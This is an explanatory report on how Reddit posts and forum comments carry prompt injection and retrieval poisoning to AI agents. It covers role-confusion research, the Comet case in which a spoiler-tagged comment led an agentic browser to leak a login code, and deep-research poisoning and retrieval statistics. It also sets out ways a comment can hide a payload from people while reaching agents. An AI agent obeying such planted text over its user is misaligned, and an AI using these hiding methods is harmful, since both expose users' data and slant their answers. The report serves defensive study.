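# Reddit posts and forum comments as carriers of prompt injection against AI agents

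## How a stranger's comment becomes an instruction to an AI agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the model and leaves the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a document or a web page. Indirect injection became a practical problem once companies connected models to the web. An AI agent is software that lets a language model run searches and open pages for a user, and often click, type and send messages.

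Many of the pages that AI agents open contain user-generated content, such as posts, comments, reviews and edits written by a site's users rather than its owner. Anyone with a free account can comment on a Reddit thread, but they do not control the site, cannot run code on it and do not know who will open the thread next. Older standards of web security treat the comment as harmless because the forum removes anything a browser could execute and displays the rest as text. However, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025) that a Reddit comment could make Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, send a user's login code to an attacker.

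### One stream of text

Before each step, an AI agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and the text of any web page into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the language model then processes. Markers label each part of the sequence with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and web pages are labelled "tool". Model developers train models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over anything in a tool's output.

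The markers indicate where text came from, but they don't enforce any separation between trusted and untrusted text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database engine can keep commands and values apart and never execute a value. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that an outsider can manipulate into acting on their behalf, and thinks that nobody may ever fully fix this vulnerability.

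*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models tell speakers apart in practice. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical across roles except for the role markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then took text in the style of real user messages and marked it as tool output. If the markers determined the role, the classifiers would have labelled this text "tool". Instead, on four open models, they put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88% and that of "tool" never above 20%. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file using a command planted in a web page, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% when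 it registered as most user-like. Ye and colleagues conclude that models judge the speaker by how the text sounds. They examined models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to later work.

Commercial models make the same mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put text that impersonated the user into the output of an agent's tools. The agent carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time with every model in the main test, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The planted tasks were as harmless as the user's own, so these figures measure how often models mistook the planted text for the user's, and are only weak evidence of whether they would do harm. The attacker in these tests could also insert any characters, whereas a commenter would have fewer options on a forum that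 filters or rewrites them.

They attribute this to ordinary training conversations, in which the wording, layout and role marker almost always agree. A model that relies on the wrong cue still gets the right answer, so training doesn't correct it. The cues conflict only when somebody attacks. Edelman and colleagues found that models differ in how much they rely on wording and how much on layout, so it is too simple to say that models judge by style alone.

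### Three kinds of reader

A browser's page summariser sends some or all of the text of the open page to a model, which returns a summary. Since the user has already chosen the page, the attacker needs only a thread that people visit, without any help from a search engine. A summariser with no other powers can at worst return a false summary, but it may be part of a more capable program. Comet's summary function ran on an assistant that could also open other sites, and Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to every logged-in account to summarise a Reddit discussion.

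An agent that acts on websites pursues a goal, such as booking a flight, by clicking, typing and moving between pages. A browser with such an agent built in is called an agentic browser, and it often works while the user is logged in to email, a bank or a shop. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another. This policy doesn't protect the user when the agent goes from a forum to another site, because the agent visits that site as the user would, with the user's own login, rather than through a script on the forum's page.

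A deep-research agent runs many web searches on one question and writes a report with citations. OpenAI and Google offer commercial versions, and STORM and Co-STORM are open ones. The user may never see the threads behind the report, and sometimes the agent has not opened them either. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) explain in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that Reddit blocks the simple page requests the open systems make. For Reddit pages, these systems by default use the search snippet, the extract of about 25 words a search engine returns with each result.

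### Taking over an agent and slanting its answer

An attacker may want to control what the agent does, for instance by making it delete a project or send private data somewhere the attacker can read it (exfiltration). Or the attacker may want to influence what the agent tells its user. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between steering behaviour and biasing an answer in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*.

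To take over an agent, an attacker has to get the model to obey an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. Everything above about models mistaking who is speaking applies here. The outcome is easy to check in a log, which records whether the agent opened the address or sent the message.

A comment can slant an agent's answer without containing an instruction. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the planted text is a single sentence recommending a restaurant that does not exist, and the agent includes the recommendation in its report to a user who asked about Mexican food near Austin. The model may well have correctly recognized the sentence as text from the web, but its task was to use such text as evidence. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore stop takeovers but not this attack. Zhang and colleagues call it retrieval poisoning, and strictly speaking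 it is not prompt injection, but it belongs to the same subject because it reaches agents past the same moderators and through the same searches. This can happen even without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce after surfacing an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

A report that praises a product is little proof that a comment slanted it unless one can compare it with what the report would have contained without the comment. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the restaurants and products, so their names appeared in a report only if the planted text had reached the agent. The comparison is harder to make with real promoters, who advertise things that exist.

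Some attackers combine the two methods and order the model to praise something. Of the 15,387 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the web, 1,521 were meant to manipulate a reputation in this way. On a forum, this looks harder than posting an ordinary recommendation, which can have the same effect in as few as 13 words. The model has to obey the order, and a human who sees it will recognise it as an attack.

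### The chain from post to effect

For either aim, six things have to happen. The attacker posts the text. The text survives, meaning that filters, moderators and other users leave it in place. An agent's search, or the user's own browsing, retrieves the page. The software passes the planted text to the model without cutting it off or filtering it out. The model acts on the text or accepts it as true. Finally the action or claim has an effect: the data arrives, the account changes hands, the reader buys the product. Each step presupposes the one before it, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

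Pr(effect) = Pr(posted) × Pr(survives | posted) × Pr(retrieved | survives) × Pr(passed on | retrieved) × Pr(acted on or believed | passed on) × Pr(effect | acted on or believed)

The overall success rate cannot exceed that of the least likely step. If moderators remove nine planted comments in ten before any agent arrives, the success rate cannot exceed 10%, however reliably the model follows planted instructions. But the formula describes one comment and one reader, and an attacker can post many comments and reach many readers. A comment that works on one reading in a thousand will work, on average, ten times in ten thousand readings.

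Zhang and colleagues use a shortened version of this chain. They define exposure, E, as the event that a search retrieves the altered page and returns its planted text to the agent, and M as the event that the report mentions the invented name. They saw no mention without exposure, so Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E). For Co-STORM, with one altered snippet, exposure was 60.6% and mentions followed in 50.6% of exposed runs, which gives 30.7% overall. The researchers call exposure the bottleneck. This is true of citations, since Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but for mentions Pr(M | E) was the smaller factor. The calculation doesn't cover whether a planted comment would survive on a site, because the researchers posted nothing and inserted the text between the search engine and the agent. It also leaves out the last link, whether a reader acts on the report.

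Other experiments start at a later step. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) sent agents straight to a page with a planted post on private copies of a forum and a code-hosting site, so they assumed survival and retrieval. Depending on the model, agents began to follow the planted instruction in 16 to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 17%, which shows why acting and effect need separate factors. The researchers attribute the gap to the agents' lack of skill, which offers little reassurance now that agents are far more capable than the ones they tested. *MUZZLE* (2026) makes a similar distinction and counts an attack as partial when the planted text changes the agent's plan but the execution fails.

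Two surveys of the web, a scan that Google published in April 2026 and one by Khodayari and colleagues, found posted text that was still online when it was crawled, but neither can show that a working agent ever retrieved it. Both rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Google notes leaves out most social media. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 planted instructions there. They traced only 220 of these, or 1.8%, to user interactions such as comments, and 80.6% to the site's own operator. The share from user interactions is low partly because a search for known injection phrases will not catch a comment that merely recommends a restaurant.

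Retrieval records provide evidence about the third factor, and examining what platforms let a contributor hide provides evidence about the second and fourth. Case reports show that the later links can all hold at once, but they don't show how often this happens, because in a demonstration the researchers usually post the comment and open the page themselves.

Filling in the formula with one number from each kind of study would be a mistake, because wording that works at one link in the chain can fail at another. The planted posts in *WASP* are conspicuous and urgent, which may work on a model but would also attract a moderator's attention. A mild recommendation would probably stay up longer, but it could not take over an agent.

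### A forum comment compared with an attacker-owned page

Much early research assumed that the attacker controlled a whole web page. *WAInjectBench* (2025) distinguishes the owner of a site, who can add pop-ups, insert page elements or alter the image of the page pixel by pixel, from a malicious user, who can only post. In *WASP*, the attacker can write posts and comments but cannot change the layout or edit what other people wrote. *WASP* adds that a site's owner has little need for prompt injection, because whoever runs a shop's checkout page can collect visitors' card numbers without hijacking an agent.

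*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) assumes that a site's owner is honest, because a malicious page can do harm simply by loading. It treats any content the owner cannot vouch for as untrusted. A single page can therefore mix trusted content, such as the site's own menus and descriptions, with untrusted content, such as strangers' reviews. *Prismata* (2026) treats attacks through the untrusted regions as "cross-site" prompt injection, by analogy with cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's contribution to a page contains code. Well-run sites have defences against such code, but these don't stop a plain sentence, because it contains nothing to execute.

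A commenter has less control than a site owner over the format, length and lifetime of the text. More than half of the operator-placed instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and commenters cannot write. A search snippet has room for about one sentence. When an agent fetches a whole thread, its software may cut off the text after a fixed number of words, so that a comment near the bottom never reaches the model. The comment also has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, and moderators can delete it at any time.

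An attacker can get round some of these limits by combining a forum post with a separate website. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a short post on Reddit that sent the agent to their own site, which held the remaining instructions. This keeps the most incriminating text off the forum. Agents that arrived through Reddit gave up credit card numbers and addresses in all ten trials, but the attack failed in all ten trials where the researchers supplied the link directly. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the trust that agents place in established platforms. That may be right, but the Reddit post also contained an instruction, which the bare link did not, and all ten Reddit trials used the same post.

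A comment has an advantage over a new site in retrieval because the new site has to compete for a place in search results. Zhang and colleagues put the industry that helps sites do this at more than $80 billion a year. A commenter can skip that work by adding to a thread that search engines already return for many versions of the same question.

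## Retrieval records: how often agents read forum threads, and why

A comment in a popular thread can influence only the agents that read the thread. The thread may appear in an agent's ordinary search results, or the user or the agent may ask for Reddit by name. A person using an agentic browser may already have the thread open. Google and OpenAI also pay Reddit to send them its content directly. Reddit is trying to restrict some of the other ways agents reach its threads.

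### Search results, and searches for Reddit by name

Deep-research agents find threads much as people do. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Hal Triedman of Cornell Tech compares these systems to ten people who run Google searches and read the first ten results. An agent is therefore likely to read whatever Google ranks highly for its question. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, says in Fischer (2026), *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, that the company got a lot of search traffic over the past ten years because its archive was open.

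Tingwei Zhang, another of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. According to Triedman, many agents also take a text's similarity to the wording of the question as a sign that it is accurate. This favours forums, where people often title a thread with the same question the agent's user is asking.

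*Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a letter in which Reddit told shareholders that search referrals, meaning people clicking through from search engines, fell "meaningfully" in the third quarter of 2026 and kept falling in October. Reddit warned that its daily users, about 130 million, could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if this continued. But when a search engine's AI reads a thread and answers the question itself, the person has less reason to click, so referrals can fall while agents read as many threads as before.

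Many people add the word "reddit" to a search because they want opinions from other people rather than from shops, though it's unclear how common this is. ChatGPT has done something similar. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which it searched a single subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums), accepted results up to 3,650 days old, and took six of its eight citations from there. One case can't show how often agents search this way. In such a search, a planted comment competes only with other content in that subreddit, rather than with the whole web.

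### Licensed feeds

Google and OpenAI both pay for Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts and comments as structured data, so they don't depend on search alone. Google announced its agreement on February 22, 2024, the same day Reddit filed to go public, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Google said the API would give it "efficient and structured access to fresher information", which it would display and use for training, according to Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*. Reddit announced its agreement with OpenAI on May 16, 2024. OpenAI uses the API to bring Reddit content into ChatGPT, according to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a page of notes on the companies' announcements and Reddit's financial filings.

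When Reddit filed to go public, it described delivering data in two ways, through continuous API access and through quarterly transfers. The quarterly transfers are too slow to get a fresh comment into an answer. Continuous access could give a model a comment soon after it is posted, before any search engine has indexed the page, and in full rather than as a search snippet. Outsiders can't tell how much of the Reddit text in an answer came through the API and how much through search.

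A person familiar with the Google agreement told Fortune (2024) that it requires Google to comply with Reddit's user terms and privacy policy. If those terms oblige Google to drop deleted comments, a planted comment that a moderator removes from Reddit would also disappear from the feed.

Some of these contracts expire soon. In its 2024 filing, Reddit valued the licensing contracts it had signed that January at $203.0 million in total, with terms of two to three years, so the last of them should end around January 2027. That total excludes the OpenAI agreement, which came later. Reddit did not name the other parties or disclose what each pays. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, put Google's payments at about $60 million a year. The usual figure for OpenAI, about $70 million, is a press estimate.

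Reddit and Google were in early talks about their next agreement by September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Reddit wanted the partnership to also encourage Google's users to contribute to its forums. Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit On Google & ChatGPT AI Responses Citations & Lack Of Links* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called relations with Google and OpenAI healthy but wanted both companies to send more searchers from AI answers to Reddit's discussions. By July the Google agreement was near its end and the companies were discussing a renewal, but Reddit's leaders were questioning whether it still served them, according to Quartz (2026). The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit then published its second-quarter results without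 announcing a new licensing deal, and its shares fell 21%.

Reddit said in October 2026 that it would continue to license content, but its third-quarter filing still treated renewals as undecided, according to mythos.one. At the end of September it had $62.4 million of contracted revenue left to earn, mostly from licensing, and expected to earn $30.5 million of this in 2027. By comparison, its revenue outside advertising, which includes licensing, was $130.0 million in the first nine months of 2026. Without renewals or new deals, licensing income would probably fall sharply in 2027, and the feeds might shrink with it. Reddit would still appear in Google's results, since Google said in 2024 that the agreement didn't change its use of pages that anyone can crawl.

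### Blocked requests, snippets and the open tab

Companies without a licence have a harder time fetching Reddit's pages. Because Reddit blocks them, STORM, Co-STORM and a third open system, OmniThink, get only the search snippet, which had a median length of 24 words in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The full threads, which the researchers got from Arctic Shift, an archive of Reddit, had a median of about 1,000 words. An agent that relies on the snippet therefore sees roughly 2% of a typical thread, selected by the search engine. The researchers recorded which pages the searches returned but did not test how often a search engine would include a new comment in the snippet.

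Commercial systems with their own crawlers may receive the whole thread, but the agent's software may then discard most of it. When Zhang and colleagues supplied full threads, Co-STORM kept a combined 1,000 words from all its sources in each turn of its research, and STORM kept 4,000. OmniThink split pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and chose the three most similar to each section of its report. Whether a comment is kept therefore depends heavily on its position in Co-STORM and STORM, and on its wording in OmniThink.

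Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, and in October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, according to mythos.one. SerpApi sells search results to software developers, as does Serper, which the agents in the Cornell study used. When such a service passes on a Google snippet of a Reddit thread, the agent gets the text without contacting Reddit, so a block on Reddit's servers has no effect. A court ruling against these services could therefore stop access that Reddit can't block by technical means.

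On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site. Huffman's reasons included scraping, a better experience for users and better-targeted advertising. Most unauthorised access comes through pages that visitors can read without an account, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. Reddit will first test the requirement outside the United States and has not given a full timeline.

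The effect on agents depends on what visitors without an account will still be able to see. Fischer reports that people who follow a search result or a shared link will still be able to read the linked content, but The Verge considered this unsettled. If Fischer is right, search engines can presumably keep indexing threads, and agents will keep receiving snippets. The change would then mainly stop scrapers that move from thread to thread without logging in.

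None of these barriers stops an agentic browser such as Comet from reading the full thread in the user's own open tab. A login requirement wouldn't stop it either, because Reddit can't easily tell whether the user or the user's assistant is reading the thread.

Nobody seems to have counted how many threads agents read through users' open browser tabs. Reddit's 130 million daily users are a poor guide, because many of them use its mobile app, where a browser's assistant can't see the page. This route depends on human readers rather than search, so a busy new thread may be a better place for a planted comment than an old one that ranks well on Google.

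### What the agents retrieved

The most detailed retrieval records come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran 176 questions through the three open systems and logged every URL the searches returned. All three used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the language model and got Google results through Serper.

The researchers began with 230 questions on 199 topics. They chose topics where agents were likely to consult user-generated pages and where manipulation could do harm, such as local recommendations, health and customer support. A language model then rephrased each question ten times, changing its syntax, formality, urgency or location. With variants for different cities and products, this produced 4,334 questions. The researchers drew 11 clusters of these questions at random. One cluster contains 33 ways of asking how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service or reach its customer service, and another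 contains 11 ways of asking about the best dating apps for divorced men over 50.

Because of how the researchers chose the topics, the results describe the kind of question people already take to forums, not web searches in general. A dishonest promoter would also have the most to gain from targeting these questions.

| System | Addresses retrieved | Addresses per question | User-generated | Reddit's share of user-generated | Reddit's share of all addresses |
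|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 2,200 | 12.5 | 16.7% | 70.7% | 11.8% |
| STORM | 5,007 | 28.4 | 18.7% | 66.1% | 12.3% |
| OmniThink | 1,043 | 5.9 | 23.4% | 53.7% | 12.6% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. User-generated pages make up a larger share of OmniThink's results than of the others', mostly because of YouTube, which supplied 30.7% of OmniThink's user-generated addresses. Reddit's share of all addresses is about 12% for each system, as one would expect if that share depends mainly on Google, which all three systems used.

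The number of threads an agent reads matters more to an attacker than their share of its sources. STORM runs the most searches and retrieved about 3.5 Reddit URLs per question, compared with 1.5 for Co-STORM and 0.7 for OmniThink. An agent that searches more has more chances to retrieve a planted comment, but the comment then competes with more text.

The count of user-generated pages covers only eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. It omits Xfinity's customer forum, a source in several of the sample reports, so the true share of pages that strangers can write on must be higher than the table shows. However, some platforms are harder to exploit than others. On YouTube, the agents read titles, descriptions and any available comments, but a stranger can write only the comments.

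### The same threads under different wording

Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer, so an attacker has to find the few threads that agents will read. The attacker can't know how a user will phrase a question or which search queries the agent will write from it, since those queries differ from run to run. If each phrasing led to different pages, one comment would reach very few users.

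Zhang and colleagues test this with a measure called recurrence, the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. For an agent A, a page u and a set Q of questions on one topic:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ_{q ∈ Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Here |Q| is the number of questions and R_A(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. The term in square brackets is 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise. A thread the agent retrieves for 8 of 11 phrasings has a recurrence of 8/11, or about 0.73.

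OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 phrasings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Its recurrence, the share of questions in a cluster for which the same page was retrieved, was therefore 1. Co-STORM retrieved its most frequent page for 13 questions, and STORM retrieved its most frequent page for 16. Only clusters of 22 or 33 questions are large enough for these counts, so the recurrence of STORM's page was either 0.73 or 0.48.

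The researchers call a page "recurring" if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions in a cluster. They found 54 recurring user-generated pages for Co-STORM, 163 for STORM and 40 for OmniThink, and each system had at least one in at least 10 of the 11 clusters. This threshold is low, since a page retrieved for just two questions in the Xfinity cluster has a recurrence of only 0.06. Repetition is common, but the few most frequently retrieved pages matter far more to an attacker. When the researchers later targeted the most frequent page in each cluster, agents retrieved it in 57 to 76% of runs, depending on the system.

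The number of recurring pages varies widely by topic. With STORM, the Xfinity cluster had 48, the Amazon cluster 36, the dating cluster 24 and the weight-loss supplement cluster one. Cluster size explains part of this variation, because a page has more chances to recur among 33 questions than among 11. But it can't explain the gap between dating and weight-loss supplements, because the dating cluster has only 11 questions and the weight-loss cluster has 22. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other kinds of sites, such as those of health authorities, dominate searches about weight-loss supplements. Official sources have little information on which dating app suits a divorced man over 50, so a search engine has fewer alternatives to a forum.

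A thread that reaches one agent often reaches another. Of the 54 pages that recurred for Co-STORM, 37 (about two thirds) also recurred for STORM. Zhang and colleagues report this overlap as a Jaccard similarity of 0.20, meaning that the shared pages make up about a fifth of all the pages that recurred for either system. The figure looks small because STORM had three times as many recurring pages. All the systems used the same search service, however, so the overlap might be smaller with an agent that uses a different search engine.

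Recurrence measures only how widely an agent retrieves a page. A page can appear in the results for every question and still rank too low to influence the report. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the measurements over time, so it isn't clear how long a thread stays in the results.

### Pages retrieved and pages cited

Outsiders can see only the sources that commercial agents cite in their reports. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research (a December 2025 preview) and OpenAI Deep Research (a version built on o4-mini). User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%).

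Reddit accounted for 58.1% of Gemini's user-generated citations, or about two per report. Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a cluster, and one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity appeared 19 times.

OpenAI's agent cites far fewer sources than Gemini's, about 4 per report against 29, but this doesn't explain why it cites user-generated pages less often. At Gemini's rate, its 748 citations would have included about 90 to such pages. OpenAI's agent may retrieve few forum threads, retrieve them but prefer other sources for the report, or use them without citing them. These possibilities have different consequences for security, because a planted instruction can affect an agent as soon as the agent reads it, even if the report never cites the page.

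Citations are therefore a lower bound on retrieval, and the share of retrieved pages that get cited varies widely among the open systems. STORM cited 924 of the 935 user-generated addresses it retrieved (99%), Co-STORM cited 89%, and OmniThink cited 81 of 244 (33%). Because the share varies so much, OpenAI's three citations are not enough to estimate how many threads its agent read. Both commercial agents are also older than the companies' current models, which may choose sources differently.

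*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) examines how easily outsiders could change the sources cited in answers to political questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, between 7 and 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy to modify. The study covers a different subject and a wider category of sources than forum threads, so it doesn't confirm the Cornell percentages. It does show that agents also rely on easily altered pages for questions unrelated to shopping or customer service.

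### Citation shares in 2025 and 2026

Most other published figures come from marketing companies that track how often chatbots cite a website and sell the results to brands. These companies have an interest in making AI citations look important, and outsiders usually can't check which questions they asked the chatbots. But their figures cover far more answers than academic studies do and are the best available record of changes over time.

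In November 2025 the marketing company Profound reported that Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, based on more than 4 billion citations. But ChatGPT's citations of Reddit had already dropped from close to 60% of responses in early August 2025 to around 10% by mid-September, according to mythos.one, citing Semrush, which sells search-marketing tools. The marketing analyst Kevin Indig blamed Google's removal of a setting that returned 100 search results at once. If Indig is right, ChatGPT had been finding most of the threads it cited through Google's results, even though OpenAI was paying for Reddit's feed.

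Reddit's share of citations fell again in August 2026. *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物* (久遠, 2026) cites figures from the tracking company Promptwatch showing that Reddit accounted for an average of 0.52% of ChatGPT Search's citations after August 14. That was 86.4% less than in the stable period before, which implies an earlier share of about 3.8%. Reddit's share also fell in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but less steeply.

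The cause of the drop in ChatGPT's Reddit citations is uncertain. Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, finds that the common explanation doesn't fully establish what happened. Mohanadasan argues that the drop depends on the question and that ChatGPT has not shut Reddit out. The search in which one subreddit supplied six of eight citations supports this. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers also fell, by up to 90%, while their Google rankings stayed stable. This suggests that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT finds or cites sources, and that a good Google ranking no longer guarantees a place in its answers.

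Published shares differ so much partly because they measure different things. Semrush's 60% was the share of responses that cited Reddit at least once, while Promptwatch's 0.52% is a share of all citations. If ten answers have ten citations each and six of them cite one Reddit thread each, Reddit appears in 60% of answers but makes up 6% of citations. The Cornell table counts retrieved addresses instead. 404 Media reported that nearly a quarter of all citations in the Cornell study came from user-generated sites, but the researchers' tables put the highest share of citations at 18.9%. The only figure there close to a quarter is OmniThink's 23.4%, which is a share of retrieved addresses.

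Reddit's measured share also depends on the questions a tracking company asks. A question about cancelling a subscription is more likely to return a forum thread than one about weight-loss supplements, so the company can raise or lower the share by changing its list of questions. The share also depends on the product, even when two products come from the same company. OpenAI's ChatGPT Search usually answers quickly, while its Deep Research runs many searches for one report, so a figure for one can't be applied to the other.

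The August figures also don't show whether ChatGPT reads fewer threads or only cites fewer. mythos.one argues that Reddit "lost the credit but kept the influence" after the 2025 drop in citations, because models continue to learn from its content in training. That may be true of what models know in general, but it isn't evidence of which pages an agent reads while answering a question. Only retrieval logs could show whether ChatGPT reads fewer threads, and only OpenAI has those logs.

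## Platform inspection: what a post or comment can hide from people but not from agents

The text an agent's model receives from a Reddit thread can differ from what a person sees on the same page. Reddit stores each comment in two forms, and browsers, search engines and agents' software produce several more. A payload (the planted text) is hidden when it appears in the form the agent reads but not on the screen. Moderators and other users mostly judge a comment by what they see on the screen, so hiding a payload can help it stay on the site and reach the model.

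Documentation covers some of these differences, and researchers have tested a few. The others are inferences from how Reddit's markup and ordinary browsers work.

### Six forms of one comment

Reddit users can write comments in a rich text editor, which has buttons for bold and italics, or in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters for formatting, such as two asterisks on each side of a word to make it bold. The rich text editor is the default, according to the reference site Markdown Guide, but any user can switch to Markdown.

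Reddit stores a comment's source text and converts it into HTML, and its API supplies both. *JSON*, a wiki page in Reddit's old public code repository on GitHub, lists a "body" field, which holds the raw text with its markup characters, and a "body_html" field, which holds the formatted text as Reddit displays it. The documentation of PRAW, a Python library for Reddit's API, lists the same two fields. An agent's developer chooses which one the model receives, and the choice matters because the raw text can contain words that never appear on the page.

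A browser turns a page's HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), an internal tree of everything on the page, and draws part of that tree on the screen. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) divides web agents by whether they read the DOM, the screen or both. Agents that read the DOM have precise access to text, links and buttons but may be unable to interpret images. Others take screenshots and extract the words with text recognition. Hybrid agents do both, which makes them more capable but also gives an attacker more ways to reach the model.

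A search snippet comes from the search engine's own copy of the page, which may be older than the live page. Licensed data feeds probably carry the same fields as the API, though the contracts are not public. Few other companies may be able to use the API. Zernio, whose software publishes posts to social media, reports that Reddit has blocked third-party apps from it.

The table shows what each reader gets, assuming that an agent using the feed receives the raw text and that nobody has clicked anything before the other agents read the page.

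| Content | Person looking at the page | Agent reading the DOM | Agent reading a screenshot | Agent using the data feed | Agent using a search snippet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Yes | Yes | If on screen | Yes | If the search engine selects it | Documented |
| Text behind a spoiler tag | After a click | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown | Tested on Comet; rest inferred |
| Folded comment | After a click | Probably | No | Yes | Unknown | Feed documented; rest inferred |
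| Reply not yet loaded | After a click | No | No | After a further request | Unknown | Feed documented; rest inferred |
| Address behind a link | On hovering | If the software keeps links | No | Yes | Unlikely | Inferred |
| Source text that does not render | No | No | No | Yes | No | Inferred |
| Words in an image | Yes, unless very faint | No | Yes, including some faint ones | No | No | Tested outside Reddit |
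| Invisible Unicode characters | No | If Reddit keeps them | No | If Reddit keeps them | Unknown | Inferred for Reddit |
| Wording before an edit | No | No | No | No | Until the search engine updates its copy | Inferred |

Few of these methods work on every kind of agent. Text hidden in an image only reaches agents that look at images, and unrendered source text only reaches agents that read the raw feed. The attacker usually can't find out which kind of agent will open the thread.

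### Spoiler tags, folded comments and unloaded replies

Reddit's spoiler tag lets people discuss a film's ending without ruining it for others. The writer puts a pair of markers around the words, and the reader sees a block of colour that disappears when clicked, as Guiding Tech's *How to Use Text Formatting on Reddit* describes. The stored source contains the words as ordinary text between the markers, so an agent using the feed receives all of them.

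Whether an agent reading the page gets the spoiler text depends on whether the site sends it with the page or only after a click. s9e\TextFormatter, an independent formatting library that supports Reddit-style spoilers, includes the text in the page and makes the letters transparent on a dark background. Reddit uses its own code, but a test suggests that it also sends the text before the click. In the Comet attack, Chaikin and Sahib put their payload behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, and the browser's summary function processed it without anyone opening the spoiler. A screenshot of the same page would have shown only the coloured block.

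A spoiler tag is an imperfect disguise because everyone who scrolls past can see that the comment hides something, and a moderator can read it with one click. The tag would attract little attention in a forum about television series but much more in a thread about cancelling an internet contract.

Folding works differently because the site does it, often to comments that other users have voted down. The documentation of aPRAW, another Python library for Reddit, lists a "collapsed" field that records whether apps should fold a comment, and the same record contains the comment's full text. An agent can therefore still receive a comment through the feed after most people have stopped reading it, unless the developer has set the software to skip folded comments. Whether the text of a folded comment is also in the DOM depends on how Reddit builds the page, and there is no published test of this.

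Replies that have not loaded are hidden from agents as well as people. When a thread is long, Reddit's API replaces some of the comments with "more" objects, which contain only the comments' identifiers. According to PRAW's documentation, these objects correspond to the "load more comments" and "continue this thread" links on the website. A developer can ignore them or send further requests for the missing comments. PRAW's *Comment Parsing*, a guide to an older version of the library, put the website's maximum at 200 comments per load. That number may have changed, but the mechanism remains. If the developer ignores the "more" objects, a payload deep in a busy thread may never reach the agent.

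### Links and text that does not render

A Markdown link has two parts, the words a person sees and the address behind them. A person can check the address by resting the pointer on the link, but few people do this for every link. An agent using the feed receives both parts. An agent reading the DOM receives the address only if its software keeps links when it converts the page to text, which is likely for an agent that has to click on things. An address can contain words, so it could also carry a short message. This is an inference from how links work.

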